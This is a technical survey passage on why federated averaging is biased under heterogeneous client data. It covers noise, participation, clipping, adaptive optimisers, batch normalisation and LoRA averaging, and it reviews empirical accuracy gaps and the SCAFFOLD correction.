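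Suppose the loss curves more sharply to the right of its minimum than to the left. When noise pushes the model to the right, a large gradient soon brings it back. On the left the gradient is smaller, so the model stays longer, and its average position ends up to the left of the minimum. With one parameter and identical clients, the size of this bias is approximately

$$\frac{\gamma\sigma^2\,|f'''(\theta^*)|}{4N f''(\theta^*)^2},$$

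where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one client's gradient noise. If $\sigma^2$ and both derivatives equal 1, ten clients with $\gamma = 0.1$ have a bias of 0.0025. A quadratic has no third derivative, so noise makes its settling point fluctuate but leaves the mean where it was.

If the clients also differ, the first-order bias is the sum of the noise term and the heterogeneity bias. Unlike the heterogeneity bias, the noise term does not depend on $H$ to first order, and it falls as $1/N$. It is present even with one local step, when FedAvg is SGD on the pooled loss with a larger batch. Centralised training with the same batch and step size has the same bias, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Using a smaller step size reduces the bias, as does extrapolating from two runs with different step sizes.

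### Which clients take part

Randomly sampling clients mainly adds variance. For one client drawn uniformly from $N$ with equal weights, *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) bounds the variance of the gradient by the client's own noise plus the mean squared distance between the clients' gradients and their average. Drawing $S$ clients without replacement multiplies the second term by $(N-S)/(S(N-1))$, which is 0.09 for ten clients out of a hundred and zero under full participation. Disagreement between clients therefore makes training noisier without changing the loss minimised on average, though for non-quadratic losses this noise can add a small bias of the kind just described.

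Even random sampling changes the objective if the weights are wrong. Suppose the server samples from the opening section's two clients, which have 300 and 100 examples, by drawing one uniformly each round and rescaling the weights to add up to one. The drawn client always gets a weight of 1, so over many rounds the two count equally, and the model fluctuates around 3 instead of 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues give two ways to avoid this. The server can draw clients with probability $p_c$ and average them equally, or draw them uniformly and give each the weight $p_c N/S$ without rescaling.

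When the clients are phones, however, the server doesn't control which ones are available. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*, consider two clients with equal curvature and optima at 0 and 100. If client 1 is available in 90% of rounds and client 2 in 10%, independently, and the server averages the clients that are present, the model settles on average at about 6 instead of 50. Taking only one local step doesn't prevent this, and neither does a smaller $\gamma$. *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation is Attainable* (2025) derives an error bound for FedAvg in which the term for client drift vanishes with one local step, but the term for unequal participation remains and does not depend on the step size.

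Unequal availability matters only if it is related to the data, as when owners of newer phones both take part more often and type differently. If thousands of clients differ in availability for reasons unconnected with their gradients, the errors largely cancel. Unequal availability can also compound the effect of unequal work. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (2025) proves that the two together make training converge on a surrogate objective. If the server counts a missing update as zero and $\gamma$ is small, a client's effective weight is proportional to its data share times its number of steps times its probability of taking part.

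Xiang and colleagues also report harm from availability that varies over time. They trained 100 clients on photographs of house numbers and made all the clients' availability rise and fall together. Accuracy dropped by over 10% when the swings grew from mild to strong. But in their formula, stronger swings lower the average availability from 9% to 5%, so the server received updates from about half as many clients. No client was favoured over another, so the drop may come more from noisier or missing rounds than from a biased objective.

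The standard remedy for unequal participation is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each update by the client's probability of taking part. In the example, each of client 2's rare updates would count ten times, which restores an average of 50 but makes training noisier. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, points out that clients are selected twice. Device requirements and consent determine which clients enrol, and then battery, network and time of day determine which of them take part in a round. A server that corrects only the second stage still optimises for the wrong population. Morishita's bound on the remaining excess loss grows with the square of the weighting error and the square of the clients' gradient dissimilarity, and training for more rounds does not reduce it.

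In simulated logistic regression, correcting for both enrolment and participation came close to the result obtained with known probabilities, while correcting only for participation left a gap that widened as enrolment became more selective. These simulations favour the method because they include the variables that drive selection among its inputs. In practice, the server often has no data on people who never enrolled. Morishita suggests matching the enrolled clients to known population totals, such as the share of each region or device type, but this corrects only the differences those totals capture. No weighting can make up for the absence of a type of client that has no chance of enrolling. Centralised training on the enrolled clients' data would have the same problem.

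### Clipping at the client

Even with one local step, averaging can go wrong if each client first applies a nonlinear function to its gradient.

Clipping, the simplest case, shortens any vector longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and leaves shorter ones alone. Systems with differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the output can reveal about one person's or client's data, clip contributions and then add noise. Suppose three equally weighted clients have gradients −1, −1 and 2 at the pooled optimum. These average to zero, but with $\tau = 1$ the clipped gradients are −1, −1 and 1, which average to $-1/3$, so the model moves away from the pooled optimum. If the clients' losses all have curvature 1 and the pooled optimum is 0, the clients' optima are 1, 1 and −2, and the model settles at 0.5. As $\tau$ shrinks, it settles closer to 1, the median of the three optima.

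Clipping can also stop training. In *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates*, Islamov, Horváth and colleagues (2025) repeat an example with two clients whose optima are 3 and −3. With $\tau = 1$, the clipped gradients at any model between −2 and 2 are −1 and 1, which cancel, so the model stays where it started.

More rounds do not help in either case. The guarantee in *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) includes an error floor from clipping that disappears only if the clipping threshold is at least as large as the largest possible gradient. But a higher threshold requires more noise for the same privacy.

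Error feedback can reduce the bias from clipping. Each client keeps a running estimate of its gradient, clips only the difference between its new gradient and the estimate, and adds the clipped difference to the estimate. With exact gradients, the differences eventually fall below the clipping threshold and clipping stops. Islamov and colleagues proved that this can fail with stochastic gradients, because noise keeps triggering the clipping. They added momentum at both the client and the server to smooth the noise, and proved that the method converges however much the clients differ. The noise added for privacy still limits the final accuracy.

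### Adaptive optimisers at the client

Adam and related optimisers divide each coordinate of a step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If clients do this separately, each rescales its gradient by a different amount, so gradients that would have averaged to zero may no longer cancel. Rescaling the averaged gradient on the server avoids this problem, because a zero gradient stays zero.

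Recall the two clients with curvatures 1 and 4, whose gradients at the pooled optimum of 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.8. Suppose each client divides its gradient by its own curvature. The results are 0.8 and −0.2, which average to 0.3, so even a single step moves the model towards 0.5, the plain mean of the clients' optima. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, write the error for any scalings $P_c$ as

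$$\sum_c p_c P_c g_c - \bar P \bar g = \sum_c p_c (P_c - \bar P)(g_c - \bar g),$$

where $g_c$ is client $c$'s gradient and bars denote weighted averages. Like the heterogeneity bias, this is a covariance, here between the clients' gradients and their scalings. It vanishes if either is the same for everyone.

A test of this used random quadratic problems with 12 clients and 20 parameters, taking one exact step per round and scaling by inverse curvature. After 100 rounds, separate scalings left 45% of the initial excess loss on average, an equal mix of separate and shared scalings left 6%, and fully shared scaling left essentially none. When all clients had the same curvature, no excess loss remained under any mix. The experiment isolates the mechanism, but Adam scales by gradient size, not curvature, so the 45% figure is weak evidence about real networks.

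Evidence from neural networks is harder to interpret. In a CIFAR-10 experiment Sun and Tao describe, clients with separate adaptive optimisers reached 98% training accuracy in 575 rounds. FedLADA, which mixes each client's step with the server's previous direction, took 765 rounds to reach the same training accuracy, but only FedLADA met the 84% test accuracy target. Since the separate optimisers fitted the training data faster, their failure to meet the test target looks more like poor generalisation than failure to minimise the pooled loss.

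This issue matters now because most fine-tuning of large language models uses AdamW, a variant of Adam. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* notes that most federated LoRA methods do not synchronise the optimisers' internal estimates, and recommends prioritising the estimates of squared gradients, where small mismatches can cause large changes in the step. According to a theorem summarised in *Adaptive Federated Optimization Across Smooth and Nonsmooth Regimes* (2026), unequal step sizes, step counts and scalings can each leave a bias that does not vanish, and a correction at the clients removes it.

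### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean over the current batch and divide by its standard deviation. The loss on one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch. Because each client normalises with only its own data, the pooled loss is no longer the average of the clients' losses, as FedAvg assumes, even at the first step.

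Suppose a feature takes the values 0 and 2 on client 1, which holds cats, and 10 and 12 on client 2, which holds dogs. If the layer normalises each client's values separately, both clients get −1 and 1, and the feature no longer distinguishes cats from dogs. Normalising over all the data would have kept the two groups separate.

A second error appears when the model is used. Networks then normalise with stored statistics, and FedAvg averages these across clients. The average mean is 6, which is correct, but the average variance is 1, whereas the variance of all four values is 26. The stored statistics turn the values into −6, −4, 4 and 6, far outside the range the later layers saw in training. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, correct this by adding the spread between the clients' means,

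$$\sigma^2 = \sum_c p_c\big[\sigma_c^2 + (\mu_c - \mu)^2\big],$$

apart from a small sample-size adjustment. Here that gives $1 + 25 = 26$. For the formula to hold, all clients must compute their statistics with the same model, so they do this before local training starts.

In *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, Wang, Shi and Chang (2023) trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one local step per round, so local drift could not affect the result. Accuracy still fell sharply when the data became non-IID. They also showed that to recover the pooled gradient, clients must share both the batch means and variances and the gradients with respect to them, because backpropagation passes through those statistics. Their algorithm, FedTAN, exchanges both layer by layer, which requires many extra messages per round.

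Alternatives that use fewer resources leave some mismatch. Chen and colleagues let each client learn how much to rely on the latest global statistics and how much on its own batch. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) also aligns clients' normalisation with the global statistics, and reports that this matches centralised batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 at several levels of heterogeneity. Group normalisation, another common choice, computes its statistics within a single example. Each example's loss then depends only on that example and the model, so the clients' losses again average to the pooled loss.

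## How much accuracy is lost in practice?

Federated training on non-IID data can match the accuracy of centralised training or fall more than 50 percentage points below it. The largest losses come from artificial splits in which each client holds a single class. The gap is a few points in most recent comparisons.

An accuracy gap after a fixed number of rounds can mean that the federated model is still improving or has converged to a worse solution. More rounds help only in the first case. Researchers often report only the final accuracy, so readers can't tell which case applies.

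### One or two classes per client

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, trained small convolutional networks on ten clients with equal amounts of data. Each client made one pass through its data per round, which on CIFAR-10 meant 50 local steps with batches of 100. The centralised runs used the same networks and step sizes, but with batches ten times as large to match the clients' combined batch. The table gives test accuracies.

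| Training | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 98.7% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| FedAvg, IID | 98.7% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| FedAvg, two classes per client | 96.3% | 67.0% | 72.3% |
| FedAvg, one class per client | 92.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

Most of the accuracy loss appears only when the split is extreme. Zhao and colleagues measured a client's label skew by summing the absolute differences between each class's share of the client's data and its share of the whole dataset. With ten equally common classes, the skew is 0 for IID clients and 1.8 for clients with one class. After 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.0% at a skew of 0, 78.2% at 1.08, 69.1% at 1.62 and 44.0% at 1.8. Accuracy fell by less than three points at a skew of 1.08, which is already far from IID. A client has that skew if, for example, 64% of its images are of one class and the other nine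 classes share the rest equally.

It is hard to tell from these runs alone whether the models were still improving slowly or had stopped improving. The step size shrank by 0.8% per round, to under 2% of its initial value by round 500, so accuracy would have levelled off either way. Having clients make five passes over their data per round instead of one hardly changed the one-class result on CIFAR-10 (44.4%), so the clients were not simply short of computation.

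In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a network already trained with ordinary SGD and continued training it with FedAvg on the one-class split. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 61.7%. This drop means that FedAvg was moving the network towards a worse model, since slow training alone would have left accuracy roughly unchanged. But FedAvg reached only 43.9% from a random start, so slow training may account for part of the loss in the table.

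Hsu and colleagues trained for much longer, 10,000 rounds, on their Dirichlet splits of CIFAR-10. Each client had 500 images, and one pass through them took about eight local steps. In the most skewed setting, FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy, and adding momentum at the server raised this to 76.9%. Hsu and colleagues give 86.0% for centralised training, but they took that figure from a software tutorial rather than a matched run.

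Most of that loss was therefore avoidable without changing the data or the network. If five clients with one class each train in a round, at least half of the ten classes are missing, and the model swings towards the classes that are present. Momentum smooths these swings by combining updates from many rounds. Momentum also works with smaller client steps, which reduce drift, so the experiment does not show how much each effect contributed. Even after 10,000 rounds, runs with few clients per round converged poorly.

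### Matching the amount of training

Seo and colleagues took more care to make centralised and federated training comparable. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients and chose the batch sizes so that one round of FedAvg and one centralised pass through the data both took 100 steps of the same size. Centralised training reached about 68% accuracy. FedAvg with every client taking part reached 69% on IID data and fell to 55% as $\alpha$ decreased. The accuracy curves for small $\alpha$ did level off, so they conclude that training had converged to a much worse solution.

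Their other results make this less certain. Increasing the step size from the smallest to the largest they tried raised accuracy from 63.2% to 71.0% on IID data and from 46.4% to 61.9% on non-IID data, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 9. More local passes also raised accuracy slightly on non-IID data, from 56.2% to 57.9%, but lowered it on IID data.

If fixed-point bias were the main problem, larger local steps, and more of them, should have made it worse. Slow progress more naturally explains part of the gap, even where the curve looks flat. Seo and colleagues suggest that large steps also lead to flatter minima, which tend to generalise better. That would improve test accuracy without bringing the model closer to the pooled optimum.

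### Recent results on other data

Results from 2026 on smaller and more practical tasks mostly show less accuracy loss. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) converts rows of tabular data into images and trains a classifier on them, with five clients and a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 1$. *Type-Balanced Federated Learning for Visual Analog Meter Reading* (2026) trains a model to read dials from photographs held by eight clients. Both compare FedAvg with training on the pooled data.

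| Task | Centralised accuracy | FedAvg accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 73.4% | 71.6% | 1.8 |
| Meter reading | 87.9% | 85.4% | 2.5 |
| German credit | 78.0% | 74.9% | 3.1 |
| Wine quality | 78.9% | 74.8% | 4.1 |
| Sonar | 85.1% | 74.8% | 10.3 |

Accuracy can understate the drop in performance when classes are unequal in size. On the sonar and credit data, *Fed-IGTD* found a larger gap in macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, than in accuracy, so performance may drop more on rarer classes.

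*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) includes a control with four IID clients, in which the error in predicting an engine's remaining life was 14.16 for FedAvg, 14.02 for centralised training and 15.02 for clients training alone. The same FedAvg code failed on a split that combined two structurally different engine datasets, which suggests that the split caused the failure.

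In medicine, the size of the loss depends heavily on the dataset. *Med-MMFL* (2026) found differences of at most 1 to 1.5% between centralised and federated training on most of its datasets, and federated training sometimes did better. But on one collection of chest X-rays, centralised training beat even the best federated algorithm by nearly 7%.

*Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) compared IID with non-IID splits, averaging over many federated methods. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.6% on one task and from 64.7% to 61.4% on kidney images. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that non-IID data had little effect. The kidney result doesn't support that conclusion, because a 3.3-point drop with a p-value of 0.09 is weak evidence of harm.

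### Average drift at the optimum

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* attributes the gap between FedAvg's practical results and worst-case theory to a small average drift at the optimum. The paper computes this drift with exact gradients and divides it by $\gamma H$:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\gamma H}\Big\|\sum_c p_c(\theta^* - \theta_c^H)\Big\| = \Big\|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_c p_c\nabla f_c(\theta_c^h)\Big\|, \qquad \theta_c^0 = \theta^*.$$

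In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 4, two local steps of size 0.1 moved the average from 0.8 to 0.788, so $\rho = 0.012/0.2 = 0.06$. In the example with equal curvatures, the clients' gradients are opposed, but $\rho$ is zero because the changes in those gradients cancel. Worst-case proofs don't account for this cancellation because they square the change in each client's gradient during its local steps before averaging, so opposite changes add up. In the first example, this gives a bound of 0.0136 on $\rho^2$, whose true value is 0.0036.

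The paper measured $\rho$ on two real datasets with natural clients. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters, with one client per writer, and StackOverflow consists of forum posts, with one client per user. For each dataset, a model trained with mini-batch SGD served as an approximation to $\theta^*$, and the clients took local steps from that model. As $H$ increased, $\rho^2$ stayed close to zero while the worst-case bound slowly grew. The paper also repeated the measurement during a FedAvg run on FEMNIST. At rounds 50 and 100, the bound was about ten times as large as the quantity it was supposed to estimate.

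The paper's linear regression example shows how fast the drifts average out when clients follow the same rule but have finite, noisy samples. With $n$ examples at each of $N$ clients, gradients at the true rule typically differ by order $1/\sqrt{n}$, but $\rho$ is of order $1/\sqrt{nN}$.

A small $\rho$ does not guarantee a small bias, though. For strongly convex losses with exact gradients, the paper's theorem limits the squared distance from $\theta^*$ to about $20\rho^2/\mu^2$ after enough rounds, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature. If the loss is almost flat in some direction, even a small drift could move the model far in that direction. For a neural network, SGD finds only one of many minima, so a small $\rho$ at that minimum does not show that FedAvg would end up near it from a random start.

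Patel and colleagues raise the separate objection that a small $\rho$ cannot explain why FedAvg beats mini-batch SGD on general convex losses. Clients that share an optimum have $\rho = 0$, but the lower bound described earlier shows that FedAvg can still have no advantage in that case. So $\rho$ gives some information about where FedAvg converges, but much less about how quickly.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* proves that FedAvg is faster when $\rho = 0$, but only if every client's loss is strongly convex. This is compatible with Patel and colleagues' counterexample, in which each client's loss is flat in one direction. *Revisiting Consensus Error* instead explains FedAvg's speed by clients having similar, slowly changing Hessians. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Adaptive Weighted Aggregation in Heterogeneous Federated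 Learning*, also trace part of the mismatch between theory and practice to the usual measures of heterogeneity.

### Do simulated splits exaggerate the problem?

One-class splits almost certainly overstate the accuracy lost in practice. Few real clients have data from only one class, and Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy recovers quickly once clients hold even a few examples of the others. At a skew of 1.764, which a client has if 98.2% of its images are of one class and the rest are spread evenly across the others, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 44.0% for one-class splits.

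The near-zero drift on FEMNIST and StackOverflow suggests the same thing, but those datasets also have far more clients than the ten in a typical simulation. A fair test would keep the number of clients fixed and change only how the data is divided.

Milder Dirichlet splits may understate the loss. They change how often each class appears, but the cats on one client look much like the cats on another. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) found that Dirichlet splits made clients' label proportions very different while changing the features of their images comparatively little. The paper also divided data by features instead of labels. With 5, 10 and 20 clients, all of its non-random splits lowered FedAvg's accuracy, and a split based on the geometry of the features usually lowered it the most.

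*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) warns that relying on a single value of $\alpha$ can overestimate accuracy on non-IID data. Real clients differ in several ways at once. A hospital may have its own scanner, its own mix of patients and no cases of some disease. The review recommends using natural client boundaries where possible, with a Dirichlet split as an additional baseline.

Natural data can also make training slow without making the final model much worse. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) reports results on iNaturalist, a wildlife photo collection. In one setting with ten clients per round, FedAvg reached 37.4% accuracy after 1,000 rounds and 52.8% after 5,000, while the same method with server momentum reached 49.7% and 56.7%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 4, so most of the difference at 1,000 rounds came from slower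 training rather than a worse final model.

Results from hospitals are encouraging but do not always test plain averaging. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports that federated training across 25 health centres performed comparably to pooled training, and that 24 of the centres did better than when they trained alone. But it used a personalised method that adapts the model to each centre, so the result does not show that a single averaged model would have done as well.

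### Starting from a pretrained model

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, compared training from random and pretrained weights on CIFAR-10, divided among clients by a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$, and on three datasets with natural client partitions (FEMNIST, StackOverflow and Reddit). Clients made one local pass per round for roughly 1,000 rounds, and the server applied their average update with Adam. When training started from random weights, models trained on IID data were better than those trained on non-IID data, but this difference was much smaller with pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, extra local passes lowered the final accuracy only when training started from random weights.

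Curvature may be part of the reason. At the start of training on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the greatest curvature in any direction) was 4,843 for the random network and 662 for the pretrained one. On FEMNIST it was 356 and 26. When curvature is low, a client's gradient changes less during its local steps, so gradients that cancel at the start of the round cancel for longer. The drop on StackOverflow was much smaller, from 185 to 151, so curvature is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also found that client updates were almost orthogonal when training started from random weights and more similar when it started from pretrained ones.

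A better starting point also saves rounds, and this alone narrows any gap measured at a fixed time. *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates* (2024) derives an error bound in which the benefit of a good starting point fades over the rounds, while the error from heterogeneity remains. In a neural network, though, the starting point can also affect which solution FedAvg converges to.

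The evidence on networks is mixed, which fits this. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) found that pretraining on another image dataset helped most when ten clients' CIFAR-10 data were highly skewed. *FedYolo* (2023) found that larger pretrained transformers stayed closer to centralised accuracy than smaller ones. But *TCT* (2022) found that heterogeneity still reduced FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The paper's own method came close to centralised accuracy from the same start, so FedAvg fell short of what was possible. Zhao and colleagues' pretrained network is a more extreme case, since it got worse under FedAvg.

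### Language models that rarely synchronise

Training a large language model normally requires processors to exchange gradients at every step. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) instead let eight workers train separately for 500 steps at a time. Each worker uses AdamW, and the server applies the average update with Nesterov momentum. The researchers made the workers' data non-IID by grouping web text into clusters of similar documents and giving each worker one cluster.

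The model had 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, it trained for another 64,000 steps on the eight workers, over 128 communication rounds. The table shows its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Method | Computation relative to one worker | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronising at every step, with an eightfold batch | 8× | 15.30 |
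| DiLoCo, IID data | 8× | 15.08 |
| DiLoCo, non-IID data | 8× | 15.02 |
| One long run with eight times as many steps | 8× | 14.72 |

In DiLoCo's experiments, non-IID data slowed early training but did not make the final model worse. With 4, 16 or 64 workers, the IID and non-IID splits ended within about 0.1 perplexity of each other. DiLoCo also beat synchronising at every step, although a longer run with the same amount of computation produced a better model. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

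These results don't show that FedAvg itself works well, because Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging at the server did poorly compared with Nesterov momentum. This is probably because plain averaging progressed too slowly for so few rounds. The clusters also differ less than they might seem to. Documents about cooking and football share most of their grammar and vocabulary, and a large model can learn both subjects without having to give different answers to the same question.

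*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment at the same model size. Training with eight workers was again less efficient at first but produced a stronger final model.

### Averaging low-rank adapters

In federated fine-tuning, clients usually train LoRA adapters, the factors $B$ and $A$ of the correction $BA$. The server often averages the two factors separately, because sending the factors is much cheaper than sending their product. But the product of the averages is not the average of the products:

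$$\sum_c p_c B_cA_c - \bar B\bar A = \sum_c p_c(B_c - \bar B)(A_c - \bar A),$$

where bars denote weighted averages. Suppose each factor is a single number. One client has $B = 3$ and $A = 1$, and the other has $B = 1$ and $A = 3$. Both want a correction of 3, but the averaged factors are 2 and 2, which give a correction of 4. So this error can appear even when clients agree.

Averaging the factors $A$ and $B$ is not always wrong. They are the model's trainable parameters, so by the one-step identity, averaging them after every client takes one exact gradient step is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled loss. Averaging the products gives a slightly different result. The mismatch becomes a problem when several local steps let the clients' factors move far apart.

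Some methods avoid this error. FLoRA, which *PreLort* (2026) uses as a baseline, stacks the clients' factors side by side so that their product is exactly the combined correction. Stacking makes the adapter larger, but it also lets clients use adapters of different sizes without padding the smaller ones with zeros, as simple averaging requires.

However, exact combination does not guarantee a good result. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on written instructions and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. In the non-IID split, each client had only one of seven task types. Averaging the factors scored 60.1 on IID data and 59.4 on non-IID data. FLoRA scored 40.0 on both, the same as the model before fine-tuning. FlexLoRA, which averages the products and then compresses the result, fell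 from 57.4 to 48.8.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the last two methods had to handle clients whose adapters differed in size. But averaging the factors with adapters half as large still scored 59.1 on non-IID data. The paper attributes much of FlexLoRA's loss to how clients' adapters start each round. Whatever the reason, the error from averaging factors was clearly not the main cause of lost accuracy here.

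Other measurements also suggest that adapters lose relatively little. *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025) trained language models on news text with non-IID clients, only some of which took part in each round. Federated training raised perplexity by 8% for adapters (from 78.9 to 85.2) and by 53% for a full model with 85 million parameters (from 75.4 to 115.7). The final perplexities alone do not show whether the full model had converged or needed more rounds.

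*Resource-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data* (2025) found that moving from IID to non-IID data lowered accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 2.7% to 4.9%, depending on the method. In *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), three clients exchanged adapters without a central server. Uneven labels caused a slight drop, and on larger models the results were close to those of centralised adapters on most tasks.

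### Federated reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to improve language models' reasoning. In one common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Nayak, Askin and colleagues (2026) combined GRPO with FedAvg in *PubSwap*, using LoRA adapters and averaging the adapters' factors separately. They split mathematics problems among clients by topic, with $\alpha = 0.3$.

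Every run in the table had 360 training steps in total. The server averaged the adapters 36 times with 10 local steps per round, and three times with 120. The figures are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Model and test | Before training | $H = 10$ | $H = 40$ | $H = 90$ | $H = 120$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 55.2 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 58.4 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
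| Qwen3-1.7B, DeepMath | 14.9 | 48.9 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 34.9 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath | 51.1 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 67.4 |

Averaging a twelfth as often lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, and raised it in two of the five rows. Nayak and colleagues suggest that frequent averaging can reduce accuracy because their clients reset the optimiser's internal estimates after each round. With a more uneven split ($\alpha = 0.1$), Qwen3-1.7B scored 51.3% on DeepMath at $H = 120$, slightly above the 50.7% in the table. On medical questions with a different model, accuracy fell from 58.7% at $H = 10$ to 56.0% at $H = 120$, even though the $H = 120$ run trained for 60 more steps.

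These figures compare different amounts of local training, so they do not measure how far federated reinforcement learning falls short of training on pooled data. Nayak and colleagues also trained clients on a shared set of public problems, where a client that answered badly received correct answers from the others. With 120 local steps, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on DeepMath from 50.7% to 55.8%. Some of the gain may come from the public problems themselves rather than from better agreement between clients.

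## Can clients correct their own updates?

A client has access only to its own data, but it can store an estimate of how its gradient differs from the pooled gradient and subtract that difference from every local step. In theory, this completely removes the bias from local steps. On deep networks the gains have been uneven, and some of the methods that work best there do not remove the bias.

### SCAFFOLD, line by line

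SCAFFOLD, an algorithm that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps one extra vector on each client and one on the server. Client $c$ stores a control variate $v_c$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server stores $v$, the average of all the clients' control variates. All these vectors can start at zero. With equally weighted clients, a round goes as follows.

1. The server picks a set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the model $\theta_t$ and the vector $v$.
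2. Each client starts from $\theta_c^0 = \theta_t$ and takes $H$ corrected steps,
$$\theta_c^{h+1} = \theta_c^h - \gamma\big(g_c(\theta_c^h) - v_c + v\big).$$
3. The client computes a new control variate $v_c^+$ in one of two ways:
$$\text{option I: } v_c^+ = g_c(\theta_t), \qquad \text{option II: } v_c^+ = v_c - v + \frac{\theta_t - \theta_c^H}{\gamma H}.$$
4. It sends back its update $\Delta_c$ and the change $v_c^+ - v_c$, and keeps $v_c^+$ for the next time it takes part.
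5. The server adds the average update to the model, multiplied by a server step size if it uses one, and adds $\frac1N\sum_{c\in S_t}(v_c^+ - v_c)$ to $v$.

The correction in step 2 subtracts the client's old gradient and adds the pooled old gradient of all clients. If gradients have changed little since the clients last computed them, $g_c - v_c$ is close to zero, so the client moves roughly along the pooled gradient. If every control variate stays at zero, the algorithm is FedAvg.

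Option I needs an extra pass over the client's data. Option II needs no new gradients, because $\theta_t - \theta_c^H$ is $\gamma$ times the sum of the corrected gradients. Dividing by $\gamma H$ and undoing the correction leaves the average of the $H$ local gradients, as *Federated Optimization under Averaged Strong Convexity Assumption* (2026) shows. Karimireddy and colleagues found that option I can be more stable but that option II usually suffices, and they used option II in all their experiments.

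### Why the pooled optimum becomes a fixed point

In the earlier example, the two clients have curvatures 1 and 4 and optima 0 and 1, and their gradients at the pooled optimum of 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.8. If the control variates have these values, then $v = 0$ and client 1's corrected gradient is $0.8 - 0.8 + 0 = 0$, and client 2's is also zero. Neither client moves from the pooled optimum, however many steps it takes, whereas under FedAvg they would start to drift apart.

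Equivalently, the correction adds a linear term to each client's loss. Client 1 now minimises $\tfrac12\theta^2 - 0.8\,\theta$ and client 2 minimises $2(\theta-1)^2 + 0.8\,\theta$. Both losses have their minimum at $\theta = 0.8$, and clients that share an optimum do not bias the averaged model.

SCAFFOLD also cannot settle anywhere else if the losses are strongly convex and the steps are small. Under option II with exact gradients, once the control variates stop changing, every client's update equals $-\gamma H v$. If the model has settled, the average update is zero, so $v = 0$ and every client ends the round where it began. With small steps on a strongly convex loss, that happens only if the client never moved, which means $v_c = \nabla f_c(\theta_t)$. The pooled gradient is the average of these client gradients, which equals $v$ and is therefore zero.

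The control variates take a few rounds to learn. Starting from 0, with five local steps of size 0.1 and option II, the shared model moves to 0.461, 0.698, 0.785, 0.807 and 0.807 over the first five rounds, and is within 0.001 of 0.8 after eight. The first round is identical to FedAvg's, but FedAvg with the same settings converges to 0.693.

### What curvature still does

The correction is exact only at the point where the clients computed their control variates. Suppose those are the exact gradients at the current shared model, as in the simplified version that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse for quadratics. The corrected gradient is then

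$$\nabla f_c(\theta_c) - \nabla f_c(\theta_t) + \nabla f(\theta_t) \approx \nabla f(\theta_c) + \big(\nabla^2 f_c - \nabla^2 f\big)(\theta_c - \theta_t).$$

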